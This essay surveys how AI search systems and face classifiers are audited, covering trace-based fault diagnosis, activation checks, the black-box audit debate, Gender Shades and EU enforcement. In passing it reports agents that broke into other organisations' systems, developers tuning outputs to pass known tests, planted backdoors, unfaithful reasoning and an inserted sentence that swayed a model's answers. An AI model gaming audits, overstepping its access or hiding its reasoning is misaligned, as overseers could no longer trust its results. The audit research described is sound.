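A trace is harder to interpret when an agent searches several times, because each search depends on the results of earlier ones. In their main experiment, Pothuru and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer questions that take three searches. At one chosen step they removed the retrieved passages, replaced them with off-topic ones, or added a false or outdated claim, then let the agent continue. The agent still answered correctly after more than four in five of these faults, which left 100 wrong answers to diagnose.

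The table shows how often each method named the step with the planted fault:

| Method | Fault at step 1 (43 failures) | Step 2 (36) | Step 3 (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| AI judge reading the trace | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repairing one step | 51% | 25% | 48% |
| Always choosing step 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The coverage method picks the earliest step whose passages contain too little of the final answer. For example, one question was who is president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. The first search finds that Husodo was born in Indonesia, the second that the other country is East Timor, and the third that its president is Francisco Guterres. Passages about Husodo's birthplace would not normally mention Guterres, so the method picks step 1 even when that search worked. It picked step 1 in 96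 of the 100 failures, and its 91% reflects this tendency rather than an ability to recognise faults.

The judge and the repair test found between 25% and 48% of the faults at the later steps, while a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. The samples are too small to show much more. The 21 failures at step 3 came from only ten questions, and the repair test's true accuracy there could be anywhere from 24% to 75%. All three methods also had the correct answer, which a company monitoring live questions would not have.

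Repairing a step and producing a new answer is in principle a stronger test than reading the log. A step that looks wrong in the log may have had no effect on the answer because the agent found what it needed later, or it may look wrong only because an earlier mistake led to a bad query. To test whether a step mattered, the researchers reran its original search on clean documents, left the other steps alone and had the model answer again. If the answer is now correct, that step mattered, much as changing only the hair in a photograph would show whether hair mattered to a gender classifier.

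In a separate run of the question about Husodo, for example, the researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the passages from the second search, and the agent concluded that the sources did not name the president. The coverage method selected step 1 and the judge selected step 3. Only the repair test that left the other steps unchanged selected step 2.

The repair test can still identify the wrong step. If later searches were based on the planted fault, they still contain it after the repair. Repairing the true source may then leave the answer unchanged, while repairing a later step may correct it and make that step look like the cause. Model outputs also vary from run to run, so a new answer may be right by chance. Rerunning the same steps without a repair would control for this variation, but Pothuru and colleagues left that for later work.

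The repair test also did not clearly beat the judge in practice. They tied at step 2 in the main experiment. In the runs with an altered fact at step 2, the repair test was right 59% of the time and the judge 49%. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a third of the time.

Identifying the failing stage may be easier than identifying the exact step. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) planted faults in 480 runs of a system with separate stages, then used logs to find them without reference answers. AI judges confirmed a fault at the targeted stage in 322 runs, and the best version of the method identified that stage in 90% of these. It also raised more false alarms than competing methods. In many of the other runs, the system absorbed the planted fault. Some confirmed faults did not lead to a wrong answer, so an audit of answers alone would have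 missed them.

### What went wrong in 1,243 failed searches

Planted faults have a known location, but they may not resemble the mistakes that agents make by themselves. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, collected natural ones by running eight open-weight models on hard research questions. They annotated 1,243 failed runs, which averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. For each run, an annotator marked the step where the search went wrong, chose one of six causes and wrote a repair:

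| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Mishandled the possible answers, for example by settling on one too early | 27.2% |
| Never looked for the decisive evidence | 22.8% |
| Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
| Relied on a source without checking it | 16.5% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person or thing | 11.3% |
| Gave an answer without support, for no more specific reason | 3.0% |

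Liang and colleagues conclude that most failures are not retrieval failures, because only 22.8% came from never looking for the evidence. This does not follow if a retrieval failure means that the model lacked the information needed for a correct answer, because the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25% of the failed runs. It may have been paraphrased in some of the others, but an agent that settles on the wrong candidate early often has no reason to look up the right one. The annotators recorded which decision led the search astray, not what the retrieved passages contained.

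The choice of runs also lowers the share of retrieval failures. The annotators started with 1,674 runs that an AI judge had marked as wrong and discarded about a quarter of them. Some had acceptable answers, ambiguous questions or incomplete traces, but others were retrieval failures, in which the search engine returned nothing or every useful page was unreachable. The annotators also left out runs with several equally serious mistakes, so every remaining failure has a single main cause.

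How much an agent searches affects how it fails. Among the agents that searched least, 29% to 33% of failures came from never looking for the evidence, compared with 16% to 19% among those that searched most. The heavier searchers more often mishandled possible answers or ignored a condition in the question.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether AI models could diagnose these runs from the trace alone, without the correct answer. In their own method, GPT-5.5 examines the run in three ways, for example by working backwards from unmet conditions in the question, and then rereads the evidence to settle any disagreements. It named the exact step in 44.9% of runs and an acceptable step, either exact or close enough, in 58.7%. It identified an acceptable step, the correct cause and the correct repair in 32.3% of runs, compared with 26.6% when GPT-5.5 read the whole trace once.

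These figures measure agreement with one person's labels for each run. Four members of the research team each labelled different runs, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. An AI model had also suggested likely errors to them beforehand.

A more convincing test does not depend on the labels. The researchers took 213 failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 on the recent questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, returned the agent to the step their method had identified, and gave it the suggested repair. The agent then answered 17.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.4% when it started again from scratch and 5.6% when it was told at the same step only to reconsider its approach carefully. The gain therefore came from the suggested repair, not just from returning to the right step.

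The study included only models that show their reasoning, which many commercial products hide. Even visible reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer. Chen, Qian and colleagues asked models to reason about conflicts between a passage and what they had learned in training, then inserted a sentence saying there was no conflict and the model would trust the passage completely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models hardly changed, so their written reasoning may have had little influence on their answers. The inserted sentence worked partly as an instruction, which may explain some of Gemini's drop.

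### Reading the model's activations

With the model's weights, an auditor can examine the activations that lead to an answer as well as the text that went in. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, used them to estimate whether the passages support the answer. They average the activations for the answer's most distinctive words into a list of numbers, $v_A$, convert the passages into a list of the same length, $v_P$, and calculate the distance between the two:

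$$D = \sqrt{(v_A - v_P)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (v_A - v_P)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the numbers normally vary, so a difference counts for more where they usually vary little. If $D$ exceeds a threshold set on a few hundred examples, the method flags the answer as unsupported.

On medical questions answered by Llama-3-8B, the method had an AUROC of 0.942. AUROC is the chance that a random unsupported answer gets a worse score than a random supported one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, which saw only the question, the passages and the answer, scored 0.948. Reading the activations therefore added no accuracy beyond what a judge could get from the text, but it was far cheaper and took under a millisecond per answer instead of about five seconds.

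The score cannot identify the failing stage by itself. Yu and colleagues also tested answers that contradicted the passages and answers paired with passages from the wrong source. The first kind resembles a generation failure and the second a retrieval failure, but the method flags both as unsupported. To tell them apart, the auditor still has to check whether the passages contained the information needed to answer the question. The method was weakest when passages were on the right topic but incomplete, which is probably common in practice. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models in commercial search products.

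When a model has good passages but still answers wrongly, it may have misread them, or ignored them and answered from parametric knowledge. The text does not always show which, but the model's activations could reveal more. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses a score intended to measure how much parametric knowledge went into an answer. The score compares the words the model favours before and after each feed-forward layer, because many researchers believe these layers store facts. A high score for a wrong answer would suggest that the model had relied on parametric knowledge. That would be a reason to change how the model weighs its passages, and searching for better ones might not help.

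## Whether an audit has to find the cause

An outside auditor who has no traces can usually report how often a system fails, but not which part is at fault. Casper and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. They warn that poor audits, in which they include black-box audits, can give regulators and the public false confidence in a system. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, that auditors decide whether something is wrong and engineers find out why.

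*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target for the purpose of accountability. Under this definition, an audit may look for the cause of a failure but doesn't have to find it.

Both sides have a professional interest in the answer. O'Neil sells black-box audits, and a rule that required deeper access would make those audits look inadequate. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and could do more with better access.

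### Five points of disagreement

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box access, and O'Neil answers each of them.

An AI system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so auditors choose inputs by rules of thumb and can miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone planted during training. O'Neil replies that she uses historical data instead of invented inputs, to see how the system treated actual people. She gets as much of this data as she can, from companies that cooperate or through regulators that insist on it.

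That is a good answer for a system that has already made thousands of similar decisions, but a company's records give an auditor more than query access does. Buolamwini and Gebru did not know whose faces the companies' customers were submitting, so they could not calculate an error rate for real use. O'Neil's data could supply one, so her experience doesn't show that queries alone are enough. Historical data also cannot reveal a failure that nobody has triggered yet, and a new product has no such data. Cen and Alur, who consider black-box access the minimum for an audit, count among its advantages that auditors can test a system before release and on hypothetical cases.

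Engineers trace a problem to one part of a system so that they can repair that part, but black-box auditors can't trace it that far. O'Neil agrees but writes that this is "not a flaw", because an audit has done its job once it shows, for example, that an algorithm treats Black patients badly. The disagreement is about who should find the cause. O'Neil leaves that to the company, which works only if the company looks for the cause, and outsiders usually can't check whether it does.

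A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. O'Neil says that an auditor doesn't need to care about the reasoning if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. This is persuasive when the bias never affects the output. But Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's outputs on them and leave the flaw in place, an objection O'Neil does not answer. An auditor can make such cheating harder by changing the questions and keeping them secret, but Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors needed internal access to catch one form of it.

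Black-box methods for explaining a single decision often pick out the wrong input features, and language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. O'Neil considers explanations of algorithms almost always nonsense and would test for harm instead. But Casper and colleagues point out that European law may entitle people harmed by an automated decision to an explanation, and an error rate for their group does not provide one. Controlled changes to the inputs, as in the résumé studies, can at least show whether a particular feature affected the decision.

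A black-box audit gives developers little more than a list of failures to work with. They can train the system on those examples, but this may not remove the underlying fault. O'Neil accepts this too, but thinks an auditor who also made repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would profit from finding problems, or from finding only fixable ones. An auditor who sells repairs does have this conflict, but it is much weaker for one who identifies the faulty part and leaves the repair to the company.

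### What the companies did after Gender Shades

The follow-up to Gender Shades is a useful test of O'Neil's position, because the original audit found a problem without diagnosing it. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) sent the same portraits to the three companies' products again in August 2018. They added two products that Gender Shades had not covered, from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

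| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |

All three companies in the 2018 study had released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement for darker-skinned women did not reduce overall accuracy. The result for IBM is close to the 17.5% that its own researchers measured that month.

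The rates leave out faces that a product failed to detect. Microsoft's unrounded figure, 1.52%, is consistent with four errors among about 263 women, but the test set has about 271, so its product may have failed to detect a face in about eight portraits. Counting those as failures would raise the rate to a little over 4%, still a large improvement.

This gives O'Neil's view considerable support. The companies made large improvements without anyone outside telling them which component or training decision was at fault. But the audit had identified the group with the most errors, which gave their engineers a place to start, and those engineers had all the internal access they needed.

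The repairs did not establish the cause either. An IBM representative told MIT News in February 2018 that the company's new model used half a million images with "balanced types" and a different neural network. Because IBM changed both at once, the lower error rate doesn't show which change mattered. The new model still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

IBM later released a database of a million face images. A representative said the company's relationship with Buolamwini had informed that work, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to this use. A company that knew exactly which faces its classifier lacked might have collected far fewer.

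### How much of the improvement came from publicity

Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether publicly naming companies makes them act. The natural way to estimate this is to compare the change at the named companies with the change at the others, since all of them may have been improving anyway. On average, the named products' error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 30.0% to 7.5%. The other two averaged 26.9% in 2018. If $u$ stands for their unknown average in 2017, the estimated effect in percentage points is

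$$(7.5 - 30.0) - (26.9 - u) = u - 49.4$$

If Amazon and Kairos had not improved at all, $u$ would be 26.9 and the effect would be the full drop of 22.5 points. If their error rate had started at 35%, the effect would be about 14 points. The effect would be zero if their error rate had started at 49.4%, which is almost the 50% expected from random guessing. General progress in the industry is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

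However, something else about the named companies might explain part of it. IBM told MIT News that it had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. By that account, work began in about May or June 2017, when Buolamwini and Gebru had only just finished querying the products. They did not send the companies their results until December 19. But IBM also said it had gone on to address Buolamwini's questions directly and had used her benchmark.

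Two companies that Gender Shades had not named are also a very small comparison group, and Raji and Buolamwini did not pick them at random. They chose Amazon because police used its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. The publicity had clearly had some effect on Kairos, even though it was not a target.

The design also doesn't separate the effect of publicity from that of private notice. The companies received the paper, with their names removed, seven weeks before *The New York Times* reported the findings, so some might have acted on the private warning alone. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to tell some companies privately and name others publicly, ideally assigning them at random.

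Gender Shades is also atypical, because detecting a problem and publishing it often doesn't work as well as it did there. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon rejected the follow-up's findings in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, written by Matt Wood, a general manager at AWS, its cloud business. Rekognition is Amazon's face software.

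Wood's main complaint was that the study tested facial analysis, which includes guessing gender, but drew conclusions about facial recognition. *Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a think tank that took Amazon's side, called the two tasks as different as apple trees and apple sauce. They do differ, but Amazon also sold gender classification, which the audit measured directly. According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini answered that police can use gender to narrow a search.

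Wood also objected that the results described an outdated version of the product. The researchers ran their test in August 2018, Amazon updated the product in November, and the results came out the following January. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using older versions and asked how many had switched.

Rekognition gives a confidence score with each result. Another objection, from Wood, was that nobody could judge the results without knowing the confidence threshold the researchers had used. The threshold can greatly change the error rate. On its own version of the test, IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM's rate was lower because it counted only results with a confidence above 99%, whereas Raji and Buolamwini had accepted whichever label scored higher. Buolamwini pointed out that software can give wrong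 answers high confidence scores, and that users often keep the default settings. A fair comparison would give the error rate at several thresholds and the share of faces left unclassified at each.

Finally, Wood cited Amazon's own tests. The company had run the latest version of its software on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In April 2019, researchers defended the audit in an open letter. According to DevClass, they objected that ethnicity cannot be used as a proxy for skin type.

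The letter is right about that, but the difference probably doesn't explain the conflicting results. Suppose that only half of the 1,000 African American women in Amazon's test had darker skin by the audit's definition. If the software had misclassified 31% of that half, Amazon would almost certainly have found more than 150 errors. The new version, the choice of photographs or a confidence threshold more likely explains the conflict. Amazon's product classified about 99% of women correctly in Thong and colleagues' 2023 test, which is consistent with an improvement.

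Amazon's post does not give enough information to choose between these explanations. It gives no error rates for the six groups and no threshold for the gender test, although a missing threshold was one of Wood's complaints about the audit. It also reports that a facial recognition test at a 99% threshold produced no false matches, but not how many true matches the software missed.

### Who needs to know the cause

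Some people can act on an audit without knowing what caused the failure. In June 2020, after protests against racism in the United States, Amazon paused police use of its face recognition software for a year and IBM left the market. Neither decision required knowing why the software made mistakes.

A developer usually needs to know the cause of a failure to choose the right fix. A better search engine, for example, won't help a model that misreads the passages it is given. A developer who doesn't know the cause can still change several things, rerun the audit and keep whatever improves the score. That can work, but it is expensive, and a change that improves answers to the audit's questions may make others worse.

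The law doesn't always require anyone to find the cause of a failure. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of employers' automated hiring tools. As Cen and Alur describe it, the audit tests whether a tool has a disparate impact on protected groups, which is a question about outcomes. New York's state courts have treated AI-written filings similarly. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have reviewed it and may face sanctions if they haven't. A lawyer who cites an invented case is responsible whether the AI tool's search or its language model failed.

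Williams argues that these courts lack evidence about how often each tool fails at each task. New York's rules and guidance call for error rates and independent tests that don't exist, and direct legal aid organisations to track their own error rates. Williams also notes that a careful reader can catch an invented case, but can find an omitted controlling precedent only by redoing the research, because nothing in the document points to it. If a search misses the precedent and the model accurately summarises everything else, an audit for unsupported claims would find nothing wrong.

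A court does need to know the cause when it has to divide responsibility. Suppose a law firm sues the company that sold it a research tool, and the company blames the maker of the language model. The court can't tell from the invented case which of them is right, but it might be able to tell from the passages in the trace. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box audits can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and may not provide what a person needs to seek a legal remedy.

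Whether an audit has to find the cause therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which a starting assumption stands until there is enough evidence against it. If the law presumes that a product is sound, the injured person has to prove otherwise, usually without access to the logs. If a high failure rate were enough to reverse that presumption, the company would have to explain the failure, and it has the records to do so.

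Regulators can order a product off the market because it fails too often. They need to know more about why it fails if they want a narrower remedy, such as a change to the search index. A company can reasonably object to a ban when a small repair would fix the problem.

A buyer wants to know whether a repair will last. Suppose an AI search product gets 10% of questions wrong, and its developer corrects only its answers to the questions in a published audit. A repeat of the audit would find no errors, although the product would still get 10% of other questions wrong. The chance that it would answer $n$ new questions correctly is $0.9^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 29$. About 30 new questions would therefore probably expose a superficial repair, even if the buyer didn't know the cause of the errors. But passing this test wouldn't show whether a genuine repair will survive the next change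 to the model or the search index. The buyer would need either to know what the developer changed or to keep testing.

### Who can compel access

In the European Union, the AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind that can do many different tasks. The companies' obligations began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the articles involved:

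| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and, where necessary, obtain access to it |
| 93 | Order the company to take corrective measures |
| 101 | Impose fines |

As adopted in 2024, Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. That could go well beyond a black-box audit. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

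The Commission began with requests for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal ones on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

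On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, and legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents.

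These are all demands for documents and answers. None of the reports describes the Commission examining a model itself under Article 92.

The powers also fit AI search imperfectly, because they cover models and a retrieval failure occurs in the product around the model. An investigator would need the product's traces too. Only the Commission can use the powers, not journalists or academics. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include assessments of whether a system meets its requirements, will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

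Another European law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, covers very large online platforms and search engines. Cen and Alur explain that it requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, with fines of up to 6% of global turnover for companies that don't comply. It also gives some researchers special access to data and systems so they can look for problems that regulators may not have considered. Google's AI Overviews are part of a search engine the law covers, so in principle an audit or research project could examine them. But the yearly audits check whether a company meets its legal duties, which it could do without anyone finding the cause of a particular wrong answer. Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they have a contract with the company they audit.

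### What an audit report should state

Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. O'Neil's reply is a good illustration, since the work that she calls black-box auditing includes company records that most outsiders never see. The other disputes and studies suggest several more things to report:

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
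|---|---|
| Access, who granted it and on what terms | Readers may think that queries alone produced a result that depended on company records |
| Product, version, settings and test dates | A company can say that the results describe software it no longer sells, as Amazon did |
| How the auditors chose the cases, and how many came from each group | A test set with few darker-skinned women makes a product look more accurate |
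| Cases left out, and why | Faces that a product fails to detect disappear from its error rate |
| Confidence threshold, and the share of cases it excludes | IBM's error rate can be 3.5% or 17.0% |
| The judge's errors in both directions, and how the auditors chose the sample they checked | A reported 6% of unsupported claims could really be anywhere from 5% to 11% |

Williams would also have an audit report say how serious the errors are and how likely users are to notice them. Existing studies of legal AI measure only how often particular tools fail, and their methods differ too much for anyone to compare the results. A report should also say who paid for the audit and whether the company could remove anything from it.

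Causal statements need the most care, because readers easily take a plausible explanation for a finding. A report can avoid this by saying which statements the auditors measured, which they tested and which are conjecture. For Gender Shades, the labels might look like this:

| Statement | Status | Basis, or what would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women | Measured | 1,270 portraits, in spring 2017 |
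| Poor image quality does not explain the whole gap | Tested | The gap remained among South African members, whose portraits were of similar quality |
| The training data contained too few darker-skinned women | Conjecture | The training data, and retraining with a different mix |

In a black-box audit of AI search, the claim that the search failed is normally conjecture, even when the cited page is irrelevant. Auditors who ran a relevant test, such as pasting in the right document, should report the result and the assumption behind it. They should also name the record that would settle the question, usually the text the model received. If they keep the exact question, the time and the complete response, including any identifier the interface returns, a company or regulator with access to the logs could look up that record.
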